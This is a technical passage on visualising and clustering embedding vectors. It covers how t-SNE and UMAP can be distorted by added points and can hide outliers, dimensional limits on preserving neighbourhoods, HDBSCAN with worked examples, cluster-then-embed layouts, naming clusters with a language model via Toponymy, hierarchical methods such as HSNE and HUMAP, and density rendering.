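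At the lowest possible perplexity, 1, all of a point's affinity goes to its nearest neighbour. Bergam and colleagues prove that, in this case, adding one point can make a dataset with a silhouette score of 0.42 indistinguishable from one with no clusters. For ordinary perplexities they rely on experiments, in which a single added point still disrupted the t-SNE maps of 1,000 and 5,000 points. One added point affected UMAP's maps less, though several together could considerably change the shapes of the clusters.

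Bergam and colleagues repeated the test on vectors that RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, produced from 2,225 BBC news articles. Each vector has 1,024 entries, and the articles cover five topics: business, entertainment, politics, sport and technology. They made the added vectors by averaging the vectors of randomly chosen articles with the centre of one of two large clusters, which placed the added vectors between topics. Adding 220 of these, about 10% of the collection, halved the silhouette score of the original articles on the t-SNE map.

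Few collections contain vectors designed to do this. Some may contain similar ones by accident, such as long paragraphs that touch on many subjects, but the experiments don't show how common or how harmful these would be.

### Outliers that look ordinary

Adding 1,100 vectors far from the BBC articles did not reduce the score. t-SNE placed them among the others. This is convenient for a reader interested in the five topics, but it hides unusual vectors from anyone looking for them.

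Bergam and colleagues measure how far out a point is by the gap between it and all the others, divided by the diameter of the others or by 1, whichever is larger. They prove this number can't exceed about 3.27 in any stationary t-SNE layout of a large dataset, however remote the original vector was. In practice it was seldom above 0.2, and sometimes the outlier lay in the middle of the other points.

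The limit exists because even an outlier has at least 1/(2n) of the total affinity, which pulls its dot towards the rest. Repulsion depends on distance in the layout, so it weakens as the dot moves away. When the dot is three diameters from the rest of a large layout, it has at most about 1/(9n) of the total similarity. Attraction then has at least 4.5 times the weight of repulsion, so the dot moves back.

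A t-SNE map can hide outliers. In a dataset of 284,807 card payments, 492 are fraudulent, and many of these are outliers by standard statistical measures. Bergam and colleagues mapped a sample of 5,050 payments that included 50 frauds. PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the ordinary payments, but t-SNE mixed them together.

UMAP also hides outliers, and it tends to place them deep inside clusters, while t-SNE more often leaves them at the edge. This could make UMAP's clusters worse on the BBC articles. With either method, an outlier may look like a typical member of a group. Colouring each dot by its vector's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the original space would reveal the outlier.

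### Why some neighbourhoods don't fit in a plane

A different algorithm might avoid some of these failures, but others come from the lack of room in two dimensions. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, ask how many dimensions any method needs to keep neighbours close and other points apart. They start from a graph that links neighbouring points, and require a distance r and a factor α such that

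$$\text{linked points: distance} < r, \qquad \text{unlinked points: distance} \geq \alpha r$$

If α is 1 or more, a reader could recover the whole graph from the layout by linking all pairs closer than r. A smaller α allows some overlap between the distances of linked and unlinked pairs. Once two unlinked points are more than αr apart, their exact distance doesn't matter.

A star graph shows why this is hard. It has one central point linked to all the others, which are not linked to each other. With α = 1, the outer points must all lie within r of the centre but at least r from one another, and only five fit in a plane. Lowering α to 0.5 still allows at most 25, by a comparison of areas. The number that fits grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a star with n points needs a number of dimensions proportional to log n. The point added at the mean of the two Gaussian clusters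 is almost exactly like the centre of a star. It is the nearest neighbour of hundreds of points, which can't all be close to it without crowding one another.

Snoeck and colleagues prove that nearly all graphs need on the order of log n dimensions, even in spaces far more general than Euclidean space. Graphs in which every point has the same small number of links need almost as many. In Euclidean space with α = 1, nearly all graphs need a number of dimensions proportional to n.

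The constants in these theorems matter for a real map. Snoeck and colleagues use the doubling dimension, the smallest d for which 2ᵈ balls of half the radius can cover any ball. The plane's doubling dimension is 3, because four discs of half the radius can't cover a disc but eight can. The table applies their formulas to about 486,000 points, the size of the Wikipedia set, with α = 1.

| Type of graph | Type of space | Lower bound on the dimension |
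|---|---|---|
| Each pair linked with probability 1/2 | Any | 2.8 |
| 16 links at every point | Any | 2.3 |
| Each pair linked with probability 1/2 | Euclidean | about 32,000 |

The first two bounds are below 3, so they don't rule out a plane for a collection of this size. For the first type of graph, the bound passes 3 only at about a million points. The logarithmic results describe how the difficulty grows, but they are little help in judging whether a particular map is possible.

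The third bound rules out a plane, but graphs of that type can't come from the Wikipedia vectors. If every pair of paragraphs closer than some cutoff is linked, the original 768-dimensional vectors already satisfy the condition with α = 1, so the graph needs far fewer than 32,000 dimensions and is one of the very rare exceptions to the theorem. A neighbour graph like this also links only a tiny fraction of all pairs, whereas a random graph links half of them.

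Real representations have structure that random graphs lack, which should make them easier to draw, though how much easier is an open question. Snoeck and colleagues studied graphs with clusters, where links are more common inside a cluster than between clusters. If every pair inside a cluster is linked and α is at most 1, their bound depends on the number of clusters instead of the number of points. This makes sense, because a layout can then put each cluster on a single spot. If many pairs inside a cluster are not linked, the bound again grows with log n. A map may therefore show a collection's topics correctly but scramble the neighbours within each topic.

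They don't show how the limits change for data on a curved surface of low dimension, or what share of neighbourhoods a plane could preserve if it doesn't have to preserve all of them. On the Wikipedia set, t-SNE kept 26% of nearest neighbours, so a plane can preserve at least that share for that set.

### The dispute over single-cell maps

Biologists have argued most openly about whether these failures make the maps useless, because two-dimensional pictures appear in nearly all single-cell studies. Tara Chari and Lior Pachter argued in 2023 that t-SNE and UMAP are unreliable for exploring such data, and compared the pictures to art. According to a summary by Bergam and colleagues, Chari and Pachter systematically measured the layouts and found that they were highly distorted and often misrepresented neighbourhoods and clusters.

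Lause, Berens and Kobak defended the maps in 2024 as useful in practice. A review by De Bodt and colleagues cites their paper among those that score layouts against known classes, for example by how well a point's position predicts its class or how closely clusters in the layout match the classes. In the review's own results, t-SNE was best at preserving nearest neighbours, and PCA and MDS were best at preserving distances overall. It cites the 2024 paper among benchmarks in line with these results. Kobak also co-wrote the review, so it is not a neutral source.

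On the Wikipedia paragraphs, t-SNE loses many nearest neighbours but keeps many more than PCA or MDS, so its critics and defenders can both cite these results.

Each kind of measurement also has a weakness. Scores based on classes can't detect exaggerated clusters. In the earlier example with a silhouette score of 0.015, a layout that separates the two clusters completely would get the highest possible score. When all the distances in a dataset are nearly equal, measurements of distance penalize any layout with visible clusters, even correct ones, because it distorts those distances badly.

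These maps seem to be good at showing which groups exist, as their defenders say, but poor evidence of how separate two groups are, as their critics say. That weakness is a reason not to use them to judge separation, but a much weaker reason to stop drawing them.

De Bodt and colleagues defend the use of such maps, but they give an example of exaggerated separation in their maps of the genomes of 3,450 people from 26 populations. t-SNE and UMAP grouped people with recent shared ancestry, and t-SNE even picked out single families. But someone whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one parent's cluster, with nothing to show the connection to the other's. PCA placed people from Central and South America, many of whom have both European and African ancestry, between the continental groups. However, its first two components held only 5.8% of the variance, and some groups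 that overlapped in the picture were separate along the third. A map of texts could hide mixtures in the same way as t-SNE and UMAP did here. It might place a paragraph about the economics of volcano tourism among texts about volcanoes, far from any about economics.

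## Finding and naming dense regions

Readers can see groups of dots on a map, but a program has to decide which dots belong to each group before it can colour or name the groups. The usual tool, density-based clustering, finds crowded regions separated by sparser space. McInnes and Healy (2017), in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, recommend it for exploring data because it doesn't need the number of clusters in advance and can leave points unassigned. The better-known k-means needs that number and puts every point in a cluster, even if the data contain no clusters.

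### HDBSCAN on six points

HDBSCAN, which Campello, Moulavi and Sander introduced in 2013, treats a cluster as a connected region where the density is above some level. As the level rises, regions shrink and split, and the splits form a tree. The algorithm builds this tree from distances and then chooses clusters from it.

It starts with the core distance κ of each point, the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, which is small in dense regions. The mutual reachability distance between two points a and b is then

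$$d_{\text{mreach}}(a,b) = \max\{\kappa(a),\ \kappa(b),\ d(a,b)\}$$

Points in dense regions mostly keep their ordinary distances, while isolated points move away from everything else. According to the documentation of hdbscan, a Python library, without this adjustment a single stray point between two clusters could join them.

In this example, the points 0, 1, 2, 10, 14 and 18 lie on a line, k is 1 and the minimum cluster size is 3. The core distance is 1 for 0, 1 and 2, and 4 for 10, 14 and 18. Mutual reachability is the same as ordinary distance when k = 1, because two points are never closer to each other than either is to its nearest neighbour.

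HDBSCAN next builds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the points with the smallest total length. Here the tree has two links of length 1 (0–1 and 1–2), two of length 4 (10–14 and 14–18) and one of length 8 (2–10). HDBSCAN then removes the links from longest to shortest. Removing the link of length 8 leaves two groups of three points. Removing the links of length 4 separates 10, 14 and 18 from each other, and removing the links of length 1 separates 0, 1 and 2.

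In a large dataset, most removals detach only a point or two, so HDBSCAN condenses the tree. As *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* (2019) describes, a split counts only if both parts reach the minimum size. If one part is too small, the cluster continues without those points, and if both are too small, the cluster ends.

Finally, HDBSCAN measures how long each cluster lasts. It replaces distance by its inverse, λ = 1/distance, and adds up the range of λ over which each point p stays in the cluster C:

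$$\text{stability}(C) = \sum_{p\in C}\big(\lambda_p - \lambda_{\text{birth}}\big)$$

Here λ_birth is the value at which the cluster split off, and λ_p is the value at which p left it.

| Cluster | Splits off at distance | Ends at distance | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 8 | 1 | 3 × (1 − 1/8) = 2.625 |
| 10, 14, 18 | 8 | 4 | 3 × (1/4 − 1/8) = 0.375 |
| All six points | – | 8 | 6 × 1/8 = 0.75 |

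HDBSCAN selects the non-overlapping clusters with the highest total stability. The two small clusters have a combined stability of 3.0 and the whole set has 0.75, so HDBSCAN returns the two small ones. It selects the cluster of 10, 14 and 18 despite its low stability, because it compares a cluster only with the clusters that contain it or lie inside it.

The result depends on k. With k = 2, the core distances of 10 and 18 rise to 8, so every link on the right has length 8. The three points there then drop out one by one and never form a cluster.

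### Why one threshold is not enough

DBSCAN, an older method, uses one distance for the whole dataset. McInnes and Healy show that cutting HDBSCAN's tree at a single distance gives exactly the clusters of DBSCAN*, a slightly simplified version of DBSCAN. Cutting the example's tree at a distance of 1.5 gives only one cluster, points 0, 1 and 2, and leaves the other three points as noise.

In some data, no single distance threshold finds every cluster. Suppose the points are 0, 1, 2, then 5, 6, 7, then 18, 22, 26. Separating the two dense groups takes a threshold below 3, but holding the sparse group together takes at least 4. HDBSCAN finds all three groups. It keeps the two dense ones separate because their stabilities total 4.0, compared with about 1.5 for the cluster that contains both.

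A collection of representations can easily have hundreds of near-identical paragraphs in one place and a loose group on an unusual subject in another. McInnes and Healy call λ a density, but it is an inverse distance, which makes it closer to the relative local concentration described earlier.

### Noise points and small clusters

Any point outside the selected clusters is noise, but it isn't necessarily an outlier. At the threshold of 1.5, the points 10, 14 and 18 are noise although they form an evenly spaced group. If HDBSCAN selects the parts of a large cluster instead of the whole, any point that left the cluster before it split also becomes noise. Asking for finer clusters often leaves more points unassigned.

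For finer topics, the hdbscan library can also return the leaves of the condensed tree, the smallest clusters that reach the minimum size, without comparing their stabilities. *Significance Mode Analysis (SigMA) for hierarchical structures* (2022), an astronomy paper on finding groups of stars, warns that these clusters are not guaranteed to be stable and are highly susceptible to random fluctuations in density. With a minimum size of 10, ten paragraphs that happen to lie close together could be named as a separate topic.

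### Which vectors to cluster

The same program can cluster the original vectors, a version reduced to five or ten dimensions, or the positions on the map. De Bodt and colleagues advise against using two-dimensional positions for computations, including clustering, because any distortion in the layout carries over into the clusters. They usually recommend using higher-dimensional data instead, but acknowledge that clustering in the original space may be difficult.

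Noise causes part of the difficulty by adding nearly the same amount to every squared distance. Such a constant does not affect t-SNE, but it does affect HDBSCAN. Adding 100 to every squared distance in the nine-point example gives the two dense groups a total stability of 0.022, lower than the 0.171 of the cluster that contains both, so HDBSCAN no longer separates them.

Clustering before any layout can still work well. In *Cluster and then Embed*, Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025) reduced the MNIST digits to 50 dimensions with PCA and clustered them with Leiden, a method that looks for groups with many links inside and few between them in the neighbour graph. The clusters matched the true digits on 98.9% of image pairs, meaning that both put the two images together or both kept them apart. Random assignment to ten equal groups would score about 82%. However, they had tuned the method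 to return ten clusters. For the mouse brain cells the agreement was 98.3%, but random groups of equal size would already reach about 97%, because with 46 clusters and 133 known types nearly every pair is apart in both.

Reducing the vectors to five or ten dimensions is a compromise. BERTopic, a program for finding topics in texts that Maarten Grootendorst presented in 2022, does this with UMAP and then clusters the result with HDBSCAN. EVoC (also written EVōC) combines the two stages for embedding vectors. According to its *User Guide*, it builds a neighbour graph, learns a lower-dimensional version of the data much as UMAP does, and clusters that by density. Its developers claim on the package page that this gives good clusters with fewer settings and in a fraction of the time that UMAP followed by HDBSCAN takes.

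More dimensions leave more room for neighbours, but UMAP still equalises density. Even in a ten-dimensional output, the earlier clusters A and B, one twice as wide as the other, should come out about the same size. This may help HDBSCAN, since clusters of similar density are easier to find. It also means that the clusters reflect gaps in the neighbour graph more than differences in the original density, and that a faint gap may come out wide. De Bodt and colleagues call the results so far promising, but say the approach still needs benchmarks and theory.

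Clustering points by their positions on the map is quick, and the clusters match the groups a reader sees, so each name can be placed on one region. A cluster found in the original vectors may be spread over several parts of the map, with no obvious place for its name. But clusters found on the map include any artifacts of its layout and can change from run to run, as they did with ibUMAP.

Clustering the two-dimensional positions seems acceptable for labelling regions of a map. Clusters used to support a claim about the data need to come from the original vectors, or from a reduction checked against them. Colouring the map by those clusters also shows where the layout has split a group, because the same colour appears in several distant places.

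### Clustering first, then drawing

t-SNE forms clusters while it positions the dots, so a reader can't tell whether the clustering or the positioning produced a gap. Coda and colleagues reverse the usual order with Cluster+Embed, which separates these decisions into three steps.

1. Cluster the data with any method.
2. Lay out each cluster on its own, for instance with PCA or with TriMap, which tries to preserve which of two points is nearer to a third.
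3. Arrange the finished clusters on the page by shifting, rotating and reflecting them, without changing their shape or size.

The third step minimises the stress between points in different clusters:

$$\sum_{i<j}\ \sum_{l\in C_i}\sum_{m\in C_j}\big(\alpha\,\delta_{lm} - \lVert T_i(y_l)-T_j(y_m)\rVert\big)^2$$

Tᵢ is the movement applied to cluster i, and α, at least 1, stretches all the target distances between clusters by the same factor. The stretching makes room. Coda and colleagues generated ten equally distant clusters in ten dimensions, and with α = 1 the layout was a ring of radius 4.4 with clusters about 7.3 across. The ring's circumference has room for only about four such clusters, so they overlapped. With α = 2 they hardly did. A simple formula estimates a suitable value from the number of clusters κ, their average diameter τ in the layout and the average distance Δ between them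 in the data:

$$\alpha = \max\Big(1,\ \frac{\kappa\,\tau}{2\pi\Delta}\Big)$$

The table compares the TriMap version with t-SNE and UMAP. Recall is for 30 neighbours, and the correlation is the rank correlation between distances in the data and distances in the layout.

| Dataset | Recall: Cluster+Embed | t-SNE | UMAP | Distance correlation: Cluster+Embed | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
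| MNIST | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Cells from lab-grown brain tissue | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Mouse cortex cells | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

Cluster+Embed loses some neighbours but keeps the overall distances much better. Its lead in correlation is partly due to its third step, which fits the same distances that the score measures. PCA alone reached a correlation of 0.91 on the mouse cells, but its recall was only 0.11, so Cluster+Embed improves on PCA when both scores are considered. On the brain tissue, a version that used Isomap showed development over time more clearly than t-SNE or UMAP, but it drew some cortical neurons on top of other cells. Isomap follows distances along the neighbour graph.

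The gaps between clusters are still exaggerated. For the mouse cells, α was 4.63, so distances between clusters are more than four times too long compared with distances inside them. But the same factor applies everywhere and can be given in a caption. Cluster sizes are also more meaningful than in t-SNE. If the second step uses PCA, a copy of a cluster at twice the scale is drawn twice as wide.

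Clustering, the first step, is the weak point because its mistakes carry over into the picture. Coda and colleagues varied the number of clusters on MNIST and measured how well the layout kept the order of distances between the ten digits. The correlation was 0.73 with ten clusters, 0.46 with four, and 0.49 with sixteen, which split the 8s in two. On the brain tissue, it stayed between 0.86 and 0.92 with four to 28 clusters. Nobody knows the right number for a new set of representations. Points that the clustering leaves as noise are also a problem, because they have no cluster to be laid out with. Coda and colleagues suggest that they could be discarded, but that would remove the points that someone looking for anomalies wants to see.

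### From a cluster to a name

A cluster starts out as a number and a list of members. The oldest way to describe it is by its distinctive words, which are frequent in the cluster but not everywhere else. BERTopic gives each word t in cluster c a weight:

$$W_{t,c} = \mathrm{tf}_{t,c}\,\log\!\Big(1+\frac{A}{\mathrm{tf}_t}\Big)$$

The first factor is the number of times the word appears in the cluster, tf_t is the number of times it appears in all clusters together, and A is the average number of words per cluster. Suppose A is 1,000. If "volcano" appears 30 times in a cluster and 40 times overall, its weight is about 98. If "the" appears 60 times in the cluster and 6,000 times overall, its weight is only about 9. (The numbers are invented.)

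A list such as "volcano, lava, eruption, ash" is easy to interpret, but many lists are harder. Newer tools therefore give a language model both the words and some members of the cluster, and ask it for a name. The Python library Toponymy does this. Its tutorial shows how to name the regions of a map of 8,457 papers on category theory, a branch of mathematics, from the papers' titles alone.

Toponymy clusters the two-dimensional positions at several levels of detail. In the tutorial, it found 226 small clusters, then 71, 20 and 6 progressively larger ones. It also extracted 7,493 key phrases from the titles. Toponymy gives the most weight to phrases whose distribution distinguishes a cluster, and uses an embedding model to limit near-duplicates in the final list. It then selects about eight typical members of each cluster, called exemplars, and puts them in a prompt with the key phrases and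 a description of the collection.

One small cluster has 29 titles, and all but one mention gerbes, a kind of geometric object. The language model named it "Gerbe Theory and Applications". That is a good name, although it is shorter than the eight to fifteen words requested in the prompt.

When naming a larger cluster, Toponymy also uses the names of the smaller clusters inside it. For example, clusters named "Sheaf Theory and Applications" and "Quasi-Coherent Sheaves and Derived Categories" became part of a larger one named "Sheaf Theory and Derived Categories". A cluster that is essentially the same as one on the level below keeps that cluster's name. A map can also use the levels to show different names as a reader zooms in.

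Each name so far comes from a prompt about one cluster, so the language model has no information about the others. In the tutorial, it gave three clusters the same name, "Advanced Category Theory Topics", which fits nearly every paper in the collection. Toponymy checks for names that are too similar, puts the details of those clusters into one prompt and has the model generate names that distinguish them. The new names were "Advanced Topics in Derived Geometry and Topologies", "Relative Categories and Exact Completions" and "Measurable and Cellular Category Theory".

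### How a name can mislead

No published work seems to measure how often such names fit their clusters. Toponymy prompts the language model to rate, from 0 to 1, how specific the name it gives a cluster is, but this isn't an independent check. Researchers often use coherence scores for lists of topic words. These scores measure whether the words tend to occur together, but a coherent list can still describe only half of a cluster.

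Names written by a language model can be too general, as the tutorial's own output shows. In one cluster, seven of the eight exemplars were about racks and quandles, which are algebraic structures used in the study of knots. The model named the cluster "Algebraic Structures and Their Extensions" and, after the second prompt, "Higher Coverings and Extensions in Algebraic Structures". Neither name mentions racks or quandles, so someone looking for quandles on the map would pass over the cluster. The tutorial used a model from August 2024, and a stronger one might do better.

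The cluster compared with it may have been little more than a collection of leftovers. Its exemplars included "Commutativity", "Universal AF-algebras" and "Costability of Comodules". The language model named it "Abstract Structures: Commutativity, Normality, and Enrichment", apparently by stringing together words from the sampled titles. A language model will produce a fluent name for any list, so a good name is no evidence that the cluster is real. Requiring distinct names adds to the problem, because the model then has to find a difference even between two halves of a single group.

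Exemplars represent the typical members of a cluster and can miss the rest. Eight titles made up more than a quarter of the gerbe cluster, but the six largest clusters average up to about 1,400 papers each, so eight titles are well under 1% of them. Even a random sample of eight has a 43% chance of missing a subject that makes up a tenth of a cluster, and choosing typical members makes this more likely. Including the names of smaller clusters helps, but any errors in them can carry over into the larger cluster's name.

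A cluster's name may also describe something other than its subject. One cluster in the tutorial was named "French Category Theory Research", presumably because the titles were in French and the embedding model had grouped them by language. The name is useful because it reveals the grouping by language, which a name based on the mathematics alone would have hidden.

Finally, many dots have no name, and a reader may assume that the nearest name applies to them. Toponymy leaves small outlying clusters as background at the higher levels because they add little to the main themes, but these clusters can include some of the most interesting dots. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024), which maps features from a large language model, reports that many features for special formatting tokens were isolated points or small clusters away from the main body. A minimum cluster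 size of 20 would leave many of these unnamed. Drawing noise points in grey and reporting their share at each level would at least show readers how much of the collection the names cover.

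## Showing overview and detail at several scales

A map of half a million paragraphs has more dots than a screen can show clearly, and more names than anyone could read at once. Toponymy handles the names with several levels of detail. The dots need something similar, and researchers use "multi-scale" for three different solutions:

- With a multiscale objective, a program computes one layout from neighbourhoods of several sizes.
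- With a hierarchy of layouts, it first lays out a few representative points, then computes a new layout when the reader opens a region.
- With a zoomable map, it keeps one layout and draws it differently at each zoom level.

### Several neighbourhood sizes in one loss

Ordinary t-SNE has one perplexity for the whole layout. At a perplexity of 30, a paragraph has almost no affinity for anything beyond its nearest hundred or so neighbours, so attraction holds small groups together but does little to arrange them. In 2014, Lee, Peluffo-Ordóñez and Verleysen, in *Multiscale stochastic neighbor embedding*, replaced the single Gaussian curve around each vector with several curves of increasing width. The simplest version averages the affinities from all L curves:

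$$p_{j|i} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{h=1}^{L} p^{(h)}_{j|i}$$

The user no longer has to choose a perplexity. If the perplexity starts at 2 and doubles with each curve, 18 curves are enough to cover about half of the Wikipedia paragraphs.

In the earlier example, a vector with neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 had affinities of 0.73, 0.23, 0.03 and 0.002 at perplexity 2. A wider curve, with σ = 2, gives 0.45, 0.31, 0.17 and 0.07. Averaging the two sets of affinities gives 0.59, 0.27, 0.10 and 0.04. The nearest neighbour still has the largest share, but the farthest neighbour's share is about 16 times as large as before. Over a whole dataset, many small affinities like this pull related clusters towards each other.

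On the mouse cortex cells, t-SNE and UMAP showed about a dozen cell families but not how these group into larger classes. According to de Bodt and colleagues, multiscale t-SNE partly fixes this. It keeps neighbours together about as well as t-SNE and arranges the clusters much as MDS does.

The wide curves make the method slow because they give each vector noticeable affinity for thousands of others, too many for a sparse neighbour graph to cover. A Python package on PyPI has faster versions. In *Perplexity-free t-SNE and twice Student tt-SNE*, De Bodt, Mulders and colleagues replaced the Gaussian with a t-distribution whose tail depends on the intrinsic dimension. In *Perplexity-free Parametric t-SNE* (2020), a neural network computes the positions, so it can also place new vectors on an existing map. On several datasets, this version kept neighbours about as well as t-SNE at the best perplexity.

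A multiscale objective doesn't bring back density, because each of its widths still adapts to the local distances.

### Choosing landmarks

*Hierarchical Stochastic Neighbor Embedding* (Pezzotti, Höllt and colleagues, 2016) presents a method called HSNE. It picks a small share of the vectors in the full dataset as landmarks, then picks a smaller set from those, and so on until few enough remain for an overview.

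HSNE picks landmarks using random walks on the neighbour graph. At each step, a walk moves from a vector to one of its neighbours, with a probability equal to the vector's t-SNE affinity for that neighbour. The program starts 100 walks of 50 steps at every vector and counts how many end at each one. By default, a vector becomes a landmark if at least 150 walks end there, which is one and a half times the average of 100.

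Walks tend to end in dense regions, which keeps stray points out of the overview but can also leave out small groups. Pezzotti and colleagues mapped about a million pixels, each with 12 brightness values, from images of the Sun. The overview had 352 landmarks in two clusters, the Sun's surface and the space around it. Every image also had a logo, whose pixels formed a separate cluster only after the user opened the cluster for space. A small family of unusual features could be missing from an overview in the same way.

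### Similarity between landmarks

Landmarks that are equally far apart may have a continuous band of vectors between them or nothing between them. To tell these cases apart, HSNE computes which vectors each landmark represents. It starts new walks at every vector and stops each one at the first landmark it reaches. A landmark's influence on a vector is the share of that vector's walks that stop at the landmark.

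Suppose there are five paragraphs, and P1, P3 and P5 are landmarks. (The numbers are invented.)

| Paragraph | Influence of P1 | Influence of P3 | Influence of P5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| P2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| P3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| P4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| P5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Total (weight) | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The similarity of landmarks i and j depends on how much their influence overlaps:

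$$\text{overlap}(i,j) = \sum_k I(k,i)\,I(k,j)\,W(k)$$

I(k, i) is the influence of landmark i on point k, and W(k) is the weight of k, which is 1 for an original vector. P1 and P3 overlap by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, P3 and P5 by 0.16, and P1 and P5 not at all. HSNE scales each landmark's overlaps so they add up to 1 and uses them as t-SNE affinities.

A dot on the overview may stand for fifty vectors or five thousand, so the number of dots in an area is a poor guide to the number of vectors there. HSNE therefore draws landmarks with larger weights, which represent more vectors, as larger dots.

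### Opening a region

When a reader selects some landmarks, HSNE adds up their influence on each point one level down and includes the point if the total is above 0.5. Selecting P1 brings in P1 and P2, and selecting P3 brings in P3 and P4. HSNE then runs t-SNE on only the included points.

This rule can hide points that lie between regions. If three landmarks have influences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 on a paragraph, the paragraph appears only when the reader selects at least two of them together. A lower threshold would include it, but also many points that have little to do with the selection.

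Building the hierarchy for the Sun images took 2 minutes 13 seconds on a six-core workstation, and each layout after that took a few seconds. For 100,000 photographs, each represented by 4,096 numbers from an image-recognition network, the hierarchy took 92 seconds. Biologists have used HSNE to find rare cell types. In *Visual analysis of mass cytometry data by hierarchical stochastic neighbour embedding*, Van Unen, Höllt and colleagues started from landmarks for 1.4 million immune cells and narrowed the selection to 26,000 cells that they could show individually.

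Opening a region can also show neighbours more accurately. When Pezzotti and colleagues selected the landmarks for the digit 7 on MNIST and expanded them into individual images, HSNE kept more nearest neighbours than t-SNE did. They attribute this to the smaller number of points, which makes the layout less likely to get stuck in a poor local minimum. If so, running ordinary t-SNE on the 7s alone might work just as well, and the hierarchy would mainly help readers find the 7s.

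### Keeping the reader's orientation

HSNE computes each new layout without using the positions in the previous one, so a group from the top left of the overview may appear at the bottom right. *HUMAP* (Marcílio-Jr, Eler and colleagues, 2021), a hierarchical version of UMAP, is meant to prevent this by starting each lower layout from the positions that the landmarks already have. While the program arranges the new dots, the landmarks move only 1% as much as they normally would.

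The earlier steps differ from HSNE's too. The user sets the number of landmarks on each level, and HUMAP takes the vectors where the most walks end, using ten walks of ten steps from each vector. To compare two landmarks, it counts the points that both represent and divides by the size of the largest neighbourhood of any landmark:

$$\text{similarity}(u,v) = \frac{|N_u \cap N_v|}{\max_m |N_m|}$$

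Here N_u is the set of points that landmark u represents. Users can add some of u's nearest neighbours to it to give more weight to local structure. Marcílio-Jr and colleagues say that a similarity of 1 means identical neighbourhoods, but identical neighbourhoods can also score below 1 because the formula depends on their size. If two landmarks have the same 10 points and the largest neighbourhood of any landmark has 100, their similarity is only 0.1. UMAP's rescaling of distances around each point probably corrects part of this.

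HUMAP assigns every point to exactly one landmark before a reader opens a region, usually through one of the point's nearest neighbours. So no point can disappear between regions, as can happen in HSNE, but a paragraph on the border of two topics appears with only one of them.

Marcílio-Jr and colleagues found that distances on the map of a full dataset matched distances along the neighbour graph better when the old dots could move freely than when they were held nearly still. They did not test whether stable positions help readers, leaving that to future work. Their datasets had at most 70,000 points, far fewer than the million pixels in the HSNE test. Marcílio-Jr and Eler later used HUMAP for their map of SmolLM2 features.

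The same experiments show an advantage of using a hierarchy over drawing a sample. Marcílio-Jr and colleagues ran UMAP on only the points HUMAP had chosen for its top level. This gave a correct overview of two datasets but missed the structure of the other two, one of clothing images and one of developing cells. The UMAP runs excluded the points in between, which HUMAP had already used to compute similarities.

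### Two levels of detail in one picture

Another way to keep readers oriented is to leave the rest of the map on screen. Höllt, Vilanova and colleagues (2019) point out in *Focus+Context Exploration of Hierarchical Embeddings* that every selection in HSNE opens another disconnected plot, so readers can lose track of where they are. Their version adds detail to the selected region, the focus, and keeps the surrounding landmarks at a coarser level.

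HSNE has no similarities between points on different levels. Setting them all to zero separates the focus from its surroundings but breaks any continuous shape that runs from one into the other. Some points in the focus are also landmarks on the coarser level, so Höllt and colleagues use those points' similarities on that level as a compromise. In a test on a million cells, this preserved the bend of a long structure that the simpler method had cut in two.

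The new version also shrinks the levels more gradually, keeping a quarter of the landmarks from one level to the next, while the original HSNE keeps roughly a tenth. Going from a million points to about a thousand then takes five steps instead of three, so each step back toward full detail adds fewer points.

For the million cells, building the hierarchy took 4 minutes 20 seconds and adding detail to one region took 1 minute 10 seconds, which is too slow for casual browsing. The program gives the focus more room than its surroundings, so readers shouldn't compare distances across levels. Höllt and colleagues shade the background a different grey for each level to warn readers about this.

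### How overlapping dots hide density

Many maps simply draw every dot of a single layout. Designers usually make the dots partly transparent, so that crowded areas look darker. With opacity α, the colour at a place where n dots overlap has a strength of

$$1-(1-\alpha)^n$$

| Overlapping dots | 10% opacity | 1% opacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 30 | 96% | 26% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 63% |
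| 1,000 | 100% | 99.996% |

At 10% opacity, 30 overlapping dots look like 100. An ordinary screen has 256 levels of brightness per colour, so adding more dots beyond about 60 doesn't change the displayed colour. At 1% opacity, 30 and 100 overlapping dots look different, but a single dot is almost invisible. No fixed opacity can both show an isolated dot and distinguish a hundred overlapping dots from a thousand.

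Crowding like this is common. If the 485,859 Wikipedia paragraphs were drawn as dots 3 pixels wide and spread evenly over a square of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, more than three dots would cover each pixel on average. A dense cluster could easily have a hundred dots on each pixel.

De Bodt and colleagues recommend smaller and more transparent dots. They also advise drawing large groups first, so that they don't cover the small ones, or drawing the dots in random order. Random order matters when a dataset is sorted by date or topic, because the last entries would otherwise cover most of the earlier ones.

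### Bins and smooth estimates

A program can show density accurately by counting the dots instead of drawing them. The simplest method, binning, divides the map into small cells and colours each cell by its count. A cell with 100 dots then looks different from a cell with 30, provided the colour scale separates the two counts. Large cells blur small clusters, while very small cells mostly contain zero or one dot, so the map looks like the original scatter plot again.

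Kernel density estimation avoids the hard edges of cells. It puts a small hill on every dot and adds up the hills. With Gaussian hills, the estimate at position y is

$$\hat f(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{2\pi h^2}\, \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert y-y_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\Big)$$

The bandwidth h sets the width of the hills, which matters far more than their exact shape. A small h gives every dot its own peak, and a large h merges neighbouring clusters. Contours join points where the estimate is equal, like the height lines on a hiking map.

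WizMap, an interactive viewer for large maps, draws contours this way. Wang, Hohman and Chau (2023), in *WizMap*, compute the estimate on a grid of 200 by 200 positions and choose the bandwidth by Silverman's rule. In two dimensions the textbook rule is

$$h = s\,n^{-1/6}$$

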